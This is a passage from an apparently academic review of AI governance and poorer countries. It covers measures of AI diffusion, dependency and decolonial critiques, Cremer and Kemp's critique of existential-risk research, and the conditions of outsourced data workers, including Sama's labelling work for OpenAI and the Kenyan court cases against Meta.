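Korinek and Stiglitz also used reasoning that Dafoe's readers would have recognised. They argued that economists should study large-scale replacement of labour even if its probability were only 10%, because it would be so disruptive, and they discussed the possibility that AI systems could design better versions of themselves. They raised these extreme outcomes in the same paper as their concerns about poor countries.

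### Measuring how AI reaches sixteen countries

Andersson Lipcsey (2024), in *AI Diffusion to Low-Middle Income Countries*, tried to measure how AI spreads through three channels to sixteen lower-middle-income countries, including Tunisia, Nigeria and Vietnam. Firms can pick up technology through trade in value chains, the networks of companies that each do part of the work on a product. Researchers can learn by writing papers with colleagues abroad. Programmers can get help directly from programmers elsewhere, which the study uses as a stand-in for transfers between firms.

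| Channel | Expected speed | Measure | Links with China and the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value chains | Slow | Foreign content of exports | Chinese content was 19% of Cambodia's exports and 15% of Vietnam's; American content was much lower |
| Research networks | Medium | Jointly written AI papers | Americans contributed to 7% on average, Chinese researchers to 5.5% |
| Transfers between firms | Fast | AI questions on Stack Overflow, a website for programmers | 17.3% of answers came from the United States, about 1% from China |

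Andersson Lipcsey compared the last two channels with those of Sweden, the United Kingdom, France and Hungary. Per person, the four richer countries produced 17 times as many AI papers and exchanged 11 times as many questions and answers. But the poorer countries' output of papers per person grew faster, rising by an average of 60.1% between 2018–2020 and 2021–2023, compared with 25.4% in the richer group.

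At those rates, the ratio in papers would have fallen from about 22 to 17 in three years and would take roughly another 35 years to reach one. Meanwhile, the absolute difference in papers per person grew by almost a quarter. As with Microsoft's figures on AI use, whether the gap is closing depends partly on how one measures it, though here the ratio did move in the poorer countries' favour.

The data has other weaknesses. Andersson Lipcsey could include only countries that appeared in all the datasets, which ruled out every low-income country. Andersson Lipcsey also left out India because it is itself a source of AI technology. The trade figures stop in 2020 and cover all exports, not just those related to AI. Numbers from Stack Overflow can be tiny, such as the 32 requests about AI that Myanmar's programmers made in 2020, up from eight in 2018. Many programmers have since turned to chatbots,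 so the website has become a poor guide to who is learning from whom. Above all, a published paper or an answered question does not show that a local firm is using AI, and Comin and Mestieri had found that countries diverged mainly in use.

Andersson Lipcsey favoured gradual adoption of AI, together with a global system for sharing its profits. Slow adoption could make a country less competitive, but very fast adoption could destroy jobs before its government could pay for retraining. Like security scholars, Andersson Lipcsey argued for limiting the spread of a technology, but the aim was to protect workers in the country receiving it, and that country's government would set the pace.

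### Value chains, dependency and Chile

Later researchers paid more attention to who controls the technology after it arrives. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, studied companies such as Meta and DeepSeek, which spend heavily on open-weight models. Foster treats their openness as a business strategy that resembles outsourcing, because other firms adapt the model to particular uses. The leading company keeps much of its power over those firms, but they may also learn from adapting the model, as Korean firms had learned from foreign licences. Competition for technological leadership also gives the large companies a reason to keep releasing models.

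*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) is closer to dependency theory. Herrera argues that countries away from the frontier may use AI widely without controlling the finance, infrastructure or technology behind it, and uses Spain and Chile as examples. The article does not test its framework against data, so it helps to identify possible forms of dependency but does not show how much harm they do.

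Chile, where Cardoso and Faletto wrote their book, exports copper and lithium and buys most of its advanced technology from abroad. Google's Curie cable links the country to California. A dependency theorist would see a country that exports minerals and data and pays foreigners for services that depend on them. However, Chile's national AI centre has led the development of Latam-GPT, a language model for the region built on Meta's Llama. The project gives local engineers the kind of practice that Foster hopes for, although Meta decides whether to release future versions of Llama.

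Sampath (2021), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence in an Age of Inequality*, found that fear of control by large Northern companies had crowded out a full debate about privacy in developing countries. A national AI company may raise a country's income and still misuse its citizens' medical records. Sampath wanted governments in these countries to develop their own plans for industry and privacy together.

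### The hopeful case

Some economists think that digital technology makes catch-up easier. In *Leveraging the Digital Transformation for Development*, Ciuriak and Ptashkina (2019) argued that poorer countries could skip some industrial-age infrastructure and learn from the knowledge available online. They also argued that, with good connectivity and sound government, even a tiny firm could sell worldwide from the day it opened. A software firm can start with a few laptops, while the latecomer's advantage that Gerschenkron described required large, expensive factories.

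Chang, Cong and colleagues (2023), in *Production, Trade, and Cross-Border Data Flows*, concluded that countries can benefit even from exporting raw data. In their model, countries whose industries make little use of data can supply it to countries that turn it into knowledge, and gain a "latecomer's advantage" from trade. Weber had described the same exchange as a trap. The disagreement is largely about what happens afterwards. A country can gain from cheaper and better products every year and still fail to develop the skills to make them. That failure matters much more to someone who wants the country to become another South Korea than to someone who only wants its people to live better.

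The evidence so far is mixed. The rapid growth of AI research in Andersson Lipcsey's sixteen countries suggests that knowledge is spreading, and engineers there can build on open models. But Korinek and Stiglitz cited a study by Marius Faber, who found that robots in American factories had reduced employment in Mexico. Language models may affect different jobs than the industrial robots Faber studied. Neither body of evidence measures how much income poorer countries gain or lose from AI, which economists would need to know to settle the argument.

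## The decolonial critique and the dispute over who sets the agenda, 2020 to 2022

Economists such as Korinek and Stiglitz asked how much income poorer countries would gain or lose from AI. From 2020, critics asked who decides what AI is for, and many traced the answer to European colonial rule. Most of these critics were writing about technology companies or ethics guidelines, so their work does not form a single case against AI governance. Only two, at Oxford and Cambridge, criticized research on catastrophic risk.

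### Coloniality and foresight

Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) set out the critique most fully in *Decolonial AI*. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and Png was at Oxford, so the paper came partly from inside the industry.

Colonial governments seized land, exploited labour and natural resources, and ruled other peoples directly. Coloniality is the pattern of power and knowledge that outlasted those governments. Mohamed and colleagues took the term from the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, who looked for this pattern in political authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge. A former colony may have its own parliament, for instance, while its universities still teach in English and treat European scholarship as the standard. Scholars disagree about how to undo this influence. Some want to replace Western models, others want to add neglected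 traditions to them, and a third group wants to ask whose interests any piece of science serves and whom it leaves out.

The paper also distinguishes the metropole, the centre of power in an empire, from the periphery it ruled. Dependency theorists had used the same distinction to explain why former colonies stayed poor. Mohamed and colleagues extended it to technology companies, describing the companies as metropoles and their ordinary users as the periphery. A poor neighbourhood in New Orleans can therefore be as peripheral as a town in Kenya. They admitted that careless use of the distinction reduces people's lives to crude pairs such as "North and South".

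They presented decolonial theory as a tool of foresight, by which they meant anticipating how present choices will shape the future, not forecasting what AI would be able to do or when. They looked to history for questions to ask before releasing a system. One of their examples is an American program that selected patients for extra medical care. It used past spending as a measure of need, and so rejected Black patients more often than white ones. Someone who knew the history of American medicine might have asked whether hospitals spent the same on equally sick patients of both races.

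Dafoe's group at Oxford also tried to look ahead, but it used models of competitive races and the history of nuclear weapons, which lead researchers to different questions. Mohamed and colleagues applied their method only to harms that were already known, so their paper does not show that the method would have found them in advance.

### Oppression, exploitation and dispossession

Mohamed and colleagues sorted the harms of AI into three categories. One of these, algorithmic oppression, occurs when automated systems help to keep one social group below another. Kenya's biometric identity scheme is one of their examples, and *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (Birhane, 2020) explained how the scheme might have this effect. To enrol, people needed documents, such as birth certificates, that some ethnic and religious minorities had long had trouble getting. Without enrolling, they might be unable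 to register a business, get a job or travel. Kenya's own government introduced the scheme, and Kenyan campaigners challenged it in court.

Algorithmic exploitation means that companies or other institutions take unfair advantage of people, who are often already marginalised. Examples include badly paid data work and testing unfinished software on people with weak legal protection. According to Mohamed and colleagues, the British political consultancy Cambridge Analytica tried out its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, intending to use them later in the United States and Britain. Mohamed and colleagues write that it chose these countries partly because their data-protection laws were weaker. They call this "ethics dumping", the export of practices that would be unacceptable at home.

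The dates are consistent with a rehearsal only in Nigeria. Kenyans voted in August 2017, after both the 2016 American presidential election and Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union, so the company's work there that year cannot have been a rehearsal for those votes. The company may still have taken advantage of weak laws in Kenya.

Algorithmic dispossession happens when rules concentrate power, assets or rights among a few, to the detriment of everyone else. At the 2019 summit of the G20 group of large economies, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign the Osaka Track, a declaration on cross-border data flows, because they thought it neglected their interests. Weber's work on raw data explains why they might worry, since free movement of data mostly helps whoever can analyse it. But the refusal is an odd example of dispossession, because the three governments saw the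 danger and stayed out.

### Foreign companies and local elites

Birhane, then a doctoral student in Dublin, focused more narrowly on criticizing the business model of large Western technology companies. Birhane did not reject AI in general, and praised a Kenyan team's program for detecting disease in cassava plants.

The central claim is that these companies seek the kind of control over African life that colonial governments once had, but through software and infrastructure instead of force. In 2016 Facebook announced that it would map the population of most of Africa from satellite images, and presented the project as humanitarian work. Birhane objected that Facebook had given itself the authority to decide what counts as knowledge about Africans. Facebook later gave the maps away, so they are a weak example of extraction for profit, but that does not answer the objection about authority.

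Birhane also argued that imported software holds back local products. Prebisch had made a similar case for protecting Latin American industry. Birhane's article reports that Nigeria imports 90% of the software it uses, which leaves local programmers to write add-ons. The figure does not establish that imports cause the lack of local products, since Nigerian firms may import software because nobody nearby makes what they need.

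The harshest passages are about lending by phone. Apps such as Branch and Tala, both run from California, use data from Kenyans' phones to decide who gets a loan, and Birhane argues that the industry profits by keeping poor people in debt. As further evidence of profit from the poor, Birhane notes that Safaricom, which runs M-Pesa, made $620 million in 2019 and that Britain's Vodafone controlled 40% of its shares. But Safaricom is also Kenya's largest phone company, so only part of that profit came from financial services, and the Kenyan government owned another 35%. For M-Pesa's effect on poverty, Birhane relies on Bateman, who disputes Suri and Jack's estimate.

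Some of Birhane's examples do not involve a Western company at all. Vumacam, whose cameras in Johannesburg tend to flag Black manual workers as behaving unusually, is South African. Arun (2019), in *AI and the Global South*, had a way to include such cases. Arun, a legal scholar, argued that there are many "Souths", made up of marginalised people in any country. Heath (2020), in a summary of the chapter, describes its four examples:

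- Facebook played a part in the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar, where a product designed in the North did harm in the South.
- Aadhaar, an Indian biometric database that a software billionaire helped to create, shut some people out of welfare.
- Governments and aid agencies collected biometric data from refugees in Europe.
- China sold surveillance technology to authoritarian governments, including those of Ethiopia and Zimbabwe.

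Only the Myanmar case involves a Western company and a Southern victim, so Arun's remedies apply to governments as well as companies. Both might have to assess a system's effects on human rights and consult the public before using it. This policy is specific, but it needs courts and regulators to enforce it, and Arun observed that many Southern countries have fewer of the necessary institutions. The wide definition of the South, which includes oppressed people everywhere, is also of little use to an economist who wants to know why one country is poorer than another.

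### Three tactics for AI researchers

Mohamed and colleagues proposed three tactics for changing how AI researchers work. One is a "critical technical practice", a term from the computer scientist Philip Agre, in which engineers question the assumptions behind a system while they build it, instead of leaving this to an ethics review at the end. Researchers who work on fairness would ask which groups a mathematical definition of fairness protects, and those who try to make AI act on human values would ask whose values these are. Researchers can also use AI against injustice, for instance to look for bias in medical care.

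"Reverse tutelage" means that the centre learns from the margins. For example, when developers published a description of a system that scored online comments for toxicity, they included faults that affected users had exposed and the improvements that followed.

The remaining tactic is to build political communities on solidarity instead of charity, so that people can own, contest or reject the systems that affect them. Mohamed and colleagues point to groups such as the Deep Learning Indaba, an association of African machine-learning researchers that Mohamed helped found.

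These tactics would change researchers' habits and might well prevent some harm. But they do not help governments with patents, export controls or the price of chips, and Mohamed and colleagues conceded that they are not "a conclusive solution or method".

### Who wrote the guidelines

Poorer countries were largely absent when organisations began to write rules for AI. Anna Jobin and colleagues reviewed 84 sets of ethics guidelines in *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019). The United States and Britain had produced more than a third of them, while African and South American countries were represented only through international organisations. The reviewers included only documents in languages they could read, so they may have missed others.

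*At the Tensions of South and North* (Png, 2022) cites an inventory of AI guidelines kept by AlgorithmWatch, a German research organisation. Of these guidelines, 58% came from Europe and North America and 1.4% from Africa, which has more than a sixth of the world's people. The counts show who wrote the guidelines, but not whether more African authors would have changed them.

The counts also don't cover the research agendas of Dafoe's group. Mohamed and colleagues came closest to criticising catastrophic-risk research in a passage on the Asilomar principles, a list of 23 from a 2017 conference in California. They complained that the principles concentrated on autonomous weapons and the safety of very advanced AI without recognising that such dangers reach conflict zones in developing countries first. The complaint is fair, although two of the principles call for AI's benefits and prosperity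 to be shared widely. The paper cites neither Bostrom nor Dafoe.

### The paradox of participation

By 2022 the OECD, UNESCO and several other international bodies had promised to include the Global South in AI governance. Png doubted that invitations to take part would change much, for a reason drawn from development studies. Frances Cleaver's *Paradoxes of Participation* (1999) had examined the popular practice of involving local people in aid projects and found little evidence that participation improved the lives of the most vulnerable in the long term.

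Png applied the same warning to AI. An organisation can fill its seats with Southern members while the same governments and companies choose the topics, control the money and make the decisions. A standards committee might, for example, ask a Kenyan labour lawyer to comment on a draft about transparency, then report that it consulted Africa, even if the lawyer had no chance to put the pay of data workers on the agenda. Png also notes that global AI initiatives often expect civil society groups to contribute as volunteers, so the lawyer may not be paid.

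Png therefore proposed three larger roles for Southern governments, companies, scholars and campaigners:

- They would challenge rules that exclude people, as the Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission did when they took their government's identity scheme to court.
- They would help to define what counts as harm. South Africa's digital identity card, for example, reminds some citizens of the register that the apartheid government used to segregate people by race, which a regulator in Brussels might not think of.
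- They would offer other ways to govern, such as the participatory budgeting that Brazil has tried, or alliances of Southern governments like the Group of 77.

Png wanted Southern actors to help design these roles, but did not say how many votes they should have or who would choose them. This omission is a problem because, as Png observes, governments and their citizens often want different things. A Kenyan official and a Kenyan campaigner, for example, would have given a committee opposite advice about the identity scheme.

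Png criticised the "inclusive" governance led by Northern institutions. The paper mentions runaway AI once, in a list of dangers that Northern researchers study. Still, it supports part of the charge that AI governance neglected older research. Png complains that mainstream debates left out how patents and licence fees obstruct technology transfer, a problem the Group of 77 had tried to solve with a code of conduct in the 1970s. But the decolonial critics also used only part of development studies. *Decolonial AI* draws on dependency theory and on Toyama's criticism of technology projects, but cites neither Abramovitz nor Amsden on how poorer countries catch up.

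### Criticism from inside existential-risk research

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) criticised the field that had produced the early agendas. Zoe Cremer, at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, knew that field well. They agreed that the study of human extinction was vital, but objected to what they called the techno-utopian approach, which they traced mainly to Bostrom's early papers.

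This approach combines three beliefs. Transhumanists think technologically enhanced beings could live much better lives than humans do now. Total utilitarians want to maximize total wellbeing, so they count each additional happy life as a gain. Strong longtermists think the best choice is often the one with the best effects on the distant future. Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe reflects these beliefs, because it includes any permanent failure to reach a very high level of technology. A fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years would be a catastrophe by this definition if it made no major technological progress.

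A calculation shows how such reasoning can push present poverty off the agenda. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10¹⁶ people who could live in the future if humanity stays on Earth. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million would then save 100 million lives on average (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸). Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so ending it would take more than 160 years to save as many. Cremer and Kemp answer that nobody can estimate such small changes in risk reliably, and that the numbers make guesses look scientific.

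Cremer and Kemp also argued that few people share the beliefs behind the calculation. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broader family of views that includes utilitarianism. Most people in the field worked in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of its money came from billionaires. They accepted that an unusual moral view may be correct, but thought it dangerous for such a small group to advise governments on risks that everyone faces.

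Some of the remedies worried Cremer and Kemp as much as the risks. Governments have often used emergencies to take powers they later kept, and the pair feared that an authoritarian state could use Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* to justify constant surveillance. They answered the possible defence that Bostrom was only exploring a hypothetical case by pointing out that he had published it in a policy journal, with a list of policy implications, and promoted it in a TED talk.

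The paper makes no argument about colonialism or the Global South, and lists nationality once among the ways in which the field lacks variety. But some of its recommendations would have helped to bring poorer countries into the field. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study people's vulnerability to a disaster as well as the hazard itself, as specialists in earthquakes and floods already do. Poverty makes people more vulnerable to most disasters, so this would have given the field a reason to study poverty.

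Cremer and Kemp also wanted assemblies of ordinary citizens to judge proposals for reducing risk. Of 100 members drawn at random from the world's population, about 18 would be African. Cremer and Kemp expected such a varied group to make better decisions, partly because of a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page about group problem-solving. The mathematician Abigail Thompson had objected in 2014 that the theorem does not support conclusions of this kind. An assembly might also ignore unfamiliar dangers, and finding those is part of researchers' job.

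Cremer and Kemp's advice could restrict technology more than Dafoe's did. They complained that existential-risk researchers rarely considered banning or halting dangerous technologies. A government that hopes to catch up in AI might prefer a leading company that closely guards its models but sells access to them over a worldwide ban on building them.

### Extensions to treaties and AI alignment

Mudeyi and Effoduh (2025), in *TWAILing AI Governance*, drew on Mohamed and colleagues, Png and Birhane to extend the decolonial critique to international law. TWAIL stands for Third World Approaches to International Law, a school of legal scholars who argue that international law sustains global hierarchies. Whereas Birhane had criticised companies, Mudeyi and Effoduh criticised the legal system that protects them, including investment treaties and patent rules, as well as the OECD's AI principles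 and the European Union's AI Act.

Many investment treaties let a foreign company claim compensation from a government that damages its investment. Mudeyi and Effoduh argue that such treaties prevent governments from passing laws that would reduce foreign companies' profits, including data-protection laws. This could happen, but they name no company that has used a treaty to block such a law. Nigeria, one of their own examples, has a data-protection regulation that they say requires companies to store certain data in the country.

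Their proposals are more specific than the tactics of 2020. They want international law to recognise a country's right to control its data, much as newly independent states claimed control of their natural resources. They also want any UN treaty on AI to guarantee Southern countries fair representation in the bodies that set standards.

*Algorithmic Coloniality and the Case for Relational Pluriversal Alignment* (2026) applies the critique to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. It argues that people have long treated European systems of knowledge as universal and others as merely local. Mohamed and colleagues had given only a paragraph to the question of whose values a safe system would follow.

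It is legitimate to extend the earlier works' arguments, but the claim that catastrophic-risk researchers ignored poorer countries needs evidence from what those researchers wrote. Neither Birhane's criticism of Facebook nor a count of ethics guidelines is evidence about Dafoe's agenda.

### How far the colonial comparison holds

Many readers doubt that "colonial" is the right word. Colonial rulers took land by force and punished resistance, whereas a Kenyan borrower can delete a lending app. The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung* warns that talk of empire can replace analysis with polemic, especially when it simplifies the past.

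Some scholars object because they take decolonisation more literally. Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang argued in *Decolonization Is Not a Metaphor* (2012) that decolonisation should mean giving land back to Indigenous peoples. BILT's *Decolonising AI* asks whether diversity and inclusion count as decolonisation if they leave colonial harm in place.

Whether these objections succeed depends on the kind of comparison being made. Birhane mostly claims that the companies' conduct resembles colonialism, and says openly that they do not use brute force. A resemblance can draw attention to a problem but does not explain it. Mohamed and colleagues make a stronger claim that researchers can test, which is that colonial history helped to cause the inequalities from which AI companies now profit. Their paper cites a 2012 study by Miriam Bruhn and Francisco Gallego, who found that parts of the Americas where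 colonisers had relied heavily on exploited labour are poorer today than other parts. It cites no similar study of AI. A researcher could attempt one by comparing how AI companies treat workers and users in countries with similar incomes but different colonial histories.

The University of Cape Town's *In post-colonial Africa, the ethical neutrality of AI is pure fantasy* (2026) defends a milder version of the critique. It holds that AI will reproduce old hierarchies unless people deliberately redesign it, but that AI is not inherently oppressive. GPT-5's lower exam score in Yoruba than in Spanish fits this account, but it also fits the simpler explanation that companies have more text and more paying customers in Spanish. A decolonial scholar would reply that Spanish has so many speakers because of Spain's empire.

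The approach also gives governments little to act on. Its defenders reply that somebody has to choose a problem before anyone can solve it. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI published a similar defence, arguing that funding decisions for AI projects ignore the aims of many of the people they affect. This is a good reason to broaden research, but a health minister in Malawi still has to decide whether to buy a particular model, and the impact assessments that Arun proposed would help more with that decision.

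The hardest objection for these writers is that they underestimate Southern governments and repeat a colonial habit by describing poorer countries as helpless. Mudeyi and Effoduh call African, Latin American and most Asian states "passive data providers", but they also praise Nigeria's regulation and India's national AI strategy. Png had tried to avoid this problem by citing political scientists who found that Southern countries had shaped many global rules, and by warning against both stories of helplessness and unfounded optimism. In Utrecht University's *When it comes to digital culture*, Payal Arora points out that 90% of young people live outside the West, and asks researchers to see them as inventors as well as sources of data. In *How the Global South is reimagining the future of AI*, Sahasranamam (2026) describes governments that are paying for their own computing power.

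Governments can also use their freedom badly, as the disputes over Aadhaar and Kenya's identity scheme show. Some governments have much more freedom than others because they can strike better bargains with foreign firms, as Cardoso and Faletto recognised. India could refuse the Osaka Track partly because foreign companies wanted its hundreds of millions of internet users. Malawi does not belong to the G20, so nobody asked it to sign, and it would have had much less to bargain with.

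## Research on outsourced data work and its place in AI governance, from 2005

Mohamed and colleagues counted badly paid data work among their examples of algorithmic exploitation. Data work means labelling, checking and moderating the material that developers use to train and test AI systems. Companies send much of it to poorer countries, so people in Kenya or Madagascar may help to build models that few people around them use. Researchers had been studying this work for about a decade when the decolonial critics began writing about it.

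### What data workers do

In *Where does AI come from?*, Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025) divide data work into preparation, verification and impersonation. In preparation, people produce training material by recording their voices, transcribing speech, or marking every pedestrian in street photographs so that self-driving cars can learn to recognise pedestrians. More than 50,000 people labelled the 14 million pictures in ImageNet, the dataset researchers used in 2012 to show the power of modern neural networks.

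Verification happens after release, when workers check, for example, whether a voice assistant understood its users. In impersonation, people do a job the algorithm cannot do reliably, often without the customer's knowledge. Workers on the outskirts of Antananarivo, Madagascar's capital, watched footage from "smart" cameras that supposedly spotted shoplifters automatically in some French retail chains.

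Training chatbots also requires people to rate their answers. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described the method in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors, mostly from the United States and Southeast Asia, ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The engineers used these comparisons to train a second model to predict which answer a person would prefer, then trained the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scored highly.

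Other workers read passages and label them as hate speech, violence or sexual abuse, and engineers train a detector on the labels. The company can then use the detector to block a chatbot's worst answers and to remove similar material from the text used to train later models.

### Marketplaces and outsourcing firms

On a marketplace platform, a client posts thousands of small tasks and anyone with an account can take them. The client pays per item, and the worker legally counts as an independent business. An outsourcing firm instead hires people, gives them desks and supervisors, and sells the results. Tubaro and colleagues found that clients tend to use marketplaces when they want a large and varied supply of simple data, and outsourcing firms when the work is confidential or needs close supervision.

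Many arrangements fall between the two. One French worker checked a voice assistant for an American company through a Chinese platform. The platform had advertised the job on a Japanese website and used a Spanish subcontractor for recruitment, while an Italian contractor handled daily management. A worker in such a chain might not know whom to ask about missing pay.

### What researchers knew by 2018

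Amazon opened the first large marketplace for data work, Mechanical Turk, in 2005, and named it after an eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside. Most early studies were about Americans. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 estimate that 75% of the site's workers lived in the United States and 16% in India. *Who are the Crowdworkers?* (Joel Ross and colleagues, 2010) found that most workers had another occupation, though Indians more often depended on the site for their main income.

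Clients on Amazon Mechanical Turk could refuse to pay for work and still keep it, so Lilly Irani and Six Silberman built a website where workers could review clients, which they described in *Turkopticon* (2013). Kotaro Hara and colleagues analysed 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2018). The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

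Development researchers had also begun to debate whether online work helped poorer countries. A World Bank report, *The Global Opportunity in Online Outsourcing* (2015), presented it as a promising source of jobs. In *Digital Labour and Development* (2017), Mark Graham, Isis Hjorth and Vili Lehdonvirta found benefits for workers in Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, but worried about their weak bargaining power, discrimination, middlemen who took a cut, and the difficulty of moving on to better work.

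All this research was available when Dafoe published his agenda in August 2018, and Graham and colleagues worked at his university. The best-known books came out in 2019, slightly too late for the agenda. Sarah Roberts's *Behind the Screen* described the people who moderate social media. *Ghost Work*, by the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri, followed workers in the United States and India and brought the subject to a wide audience.

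Dafoe was concerned about workers mainly because AI might replace them. Readers interested in catastrophic risks had little obvious reason to open a study of Mechanical Turk, especially when most of its workers were American. But safety researchers were already using such workers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained AI systems partly on the judgments of hired contractors. Researchers concerned with whether machines would share human values therefore had a practical reason to ask who supplied those judgments and under what conditions.

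### Four countries compared

Casilli, Tubaro and their colleagues moved the research beyond English-speaking countries. Between 2018 and 2023 they surveyed and interviewed data workers in France, Brazil, Venezuela and Madagascar, and also spent time inside four data companies in Antananarivo. Casilli and colleagues give these profiles:

| Country | Questionnaires | Usual arrangement | Workers | Role of the income |
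|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 909 | At home, on a platform for French residents | Mostly women, often with children | A supplement for over two-thirds |
| Brazil | 477 | At home, on international platforms | Almost two-thirds women | The only source for about one-third |
| Venezuela | 283 | At home, on international platforms | Two-thirds men, over half with degrees | The main source for three-quarters |
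| Madagascar | 296 | In the offices of small local firms | Over two-thirds men, three-quarters with higher education | Usually a full-time job |

The samples come from a few platforms and companies, and the researchers used different methods in each country, so small differences between the rows mean little. The studies also lack comparable hourly wages. As a rough guide, Casilli and colleagues cite an estimate by the UN's International Labour Organization that data workers on platforms earn on average $3.30 an hour, compared with $7.60 for online freelancers such as designers and programmers.

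Venezuelans often did the worst-paid work. They earned between $0.50 and $1.50 for solving a thousand captchas, the puzzles websites use to block automated programs. At ten seconds per captcha, that is 18 to 54 cents an hour. Workers accepted such rates because the platforms paid in dollars while inflation was destroying the value of local wages. A set of selfies for training face recognition paid $3 to $5, but people worried about what else the buyer might do with the photos.

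One platform limited Venezuelans to 10% of the tasks in each international project, partly because clients complained about quality. Tubaro and colleagues attribute the poor quality to power cuts, slow connections and old computers. If they are right, the digital divide lowered these workers' incomes even after they had found clients abroad.

Workers in Madagascar had contracts, colleagues and an employer who supplied the computer. They usually earned more than people in the informal economy, but about half their pay was a performance bonus. Contracts were often short, wages often arrived late, and pay did not keep up with inflation.

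Tubaro and colleagues conclude that data workers suffer mainly because they are outside the rich companies that use their work, whatever their contracts say, so making every platform worker an employee would not be enough. They recommend laws like one in France that makes large companies responsible for human rights throughout their supply chains.

The Malagasy evidence supports their argument about contracts. They also argue that low pay in poorer countries does not necessarily reflect low productivity, which is plausible, but they did not measure productivity. Employers in Antananarivo can also hire graduates cheaply because other local jobs pay so little. As long as that is true, a stronger bargaining position for workers might raise pay somewhat but would not bring it close to French wages.

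### Sama and OpenAI

The best-documented case is Sama's work in Nairobi. The San Francisco company, which began as a non-profit, marketed its data work as ethical and claimed to have helped more than 50,000 people out of poverty. For the TIME investigation *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) examined hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four employees.

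In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, for labeled text. It used the labels to train a detector of harmful text that it later built into ChatGPT. About three dozen workers read descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder, suicide and torture. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the work had mentally scarred them, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read.

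OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Workers took home between $1.32 and $2 after tax, or 11% to 16% of that rate. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. The companies and the workers disagreed about several facts:

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; some could get only group sessions | Individual and group sessions, with therapists available at any time |

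Sama said the $12.50 also had to cover buildings, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders. OpenAI replied that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. OpenAI also said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty.

The dispute about workload also matters for safety. A worker has just over two minutes for each passage at 250 passages a shift and almost eight minutes at 70, and some passages were longer than 1,000 words. One labeller asked OpenAI how to classify a story in which consent was ambiguous, and the document contains no answer. The detector learned what to block from these labels, so rushed or confused workers could have made ChatGPT less safe.

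Sama ended the contracts in February 2022, eight months early. It had begun collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI in a separate project, and said it stopped after OpenAI sent instructions that included illegal categories. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child abuse. Four employees said managers had told them the contracts ended because of bad publicity from an earlier TIME article about Sama's work for Facebook.

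When the project ended, most of the workers moved to jobs without the monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit content, and others lost their jobs. One told Perrigo that the group had protested to managers that they relied on the work to provide for their families.

### Lawsuits, unions and the end of Sama

Most of the later court cases concern a different job, content moderation. Sama also employed people to moderate Facebook posts for Meta, and one of them, Daniel Motaung, sued both companies in 2022 over exploitation and damage to moderators' mental health. When Sama gave up content moderation in early 2023, about 185 moderators brought a second case over their dismissal. Meta argued that it had not employed them and that Kenyan courts could not try a company not registered there.

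In an interim ruling in June 2023, a Kenyan judge found that Facebook was the moderators' "true employer", according to *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) by Foxglove, a British legal group that supports the moderators. The judge also ordered Meta to provide psychiatric care, *Trauma Experienced by Staff at Nairobi Facebook Hub recognised in Legal Ruling* reported. In September 2024 an appeal court confirmed that Meta could stand trial in Kenya. The moderators in the second case were seeking $1.6 billion, AP reported, or more than $8 million each.

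The labour court postponed its rulings in both cases in February 2026, according to allAfrica's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners* (2026). In April it ruled in favour of 187 moderators, according to Ground News' *Court Backs Facebook Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama* (2026). Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (2026) reports that in November a human rights group, The Oversight Lab, was still demanding compensation for data workers and stricter rules for outsourcing.

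Workers also organised outside the courts. Moderators in Nairobi voted to form a union in May 2023, and two months later four people who had worked on the ChatGPT project asked Kenya's parliament to investigate. Other workers have since founded the Data Labelers Association.

Sama kept labelling data for Meta until April 2026, when Meta ended a major contract and Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi. *Kenyan firm sacks more than 1,000 workers after losing Meta contract* (Booth, 2026) reports that the workers got six days' notice. In November Sama began to liquidate and blamed the lawsuits, according to *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026). The loss of such a large contract seven months earlier is at least as plausible a cause. If Sama has little money left, the moderators' chances of compensation will depend heavily on whether the courts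 hold Meta responsible.

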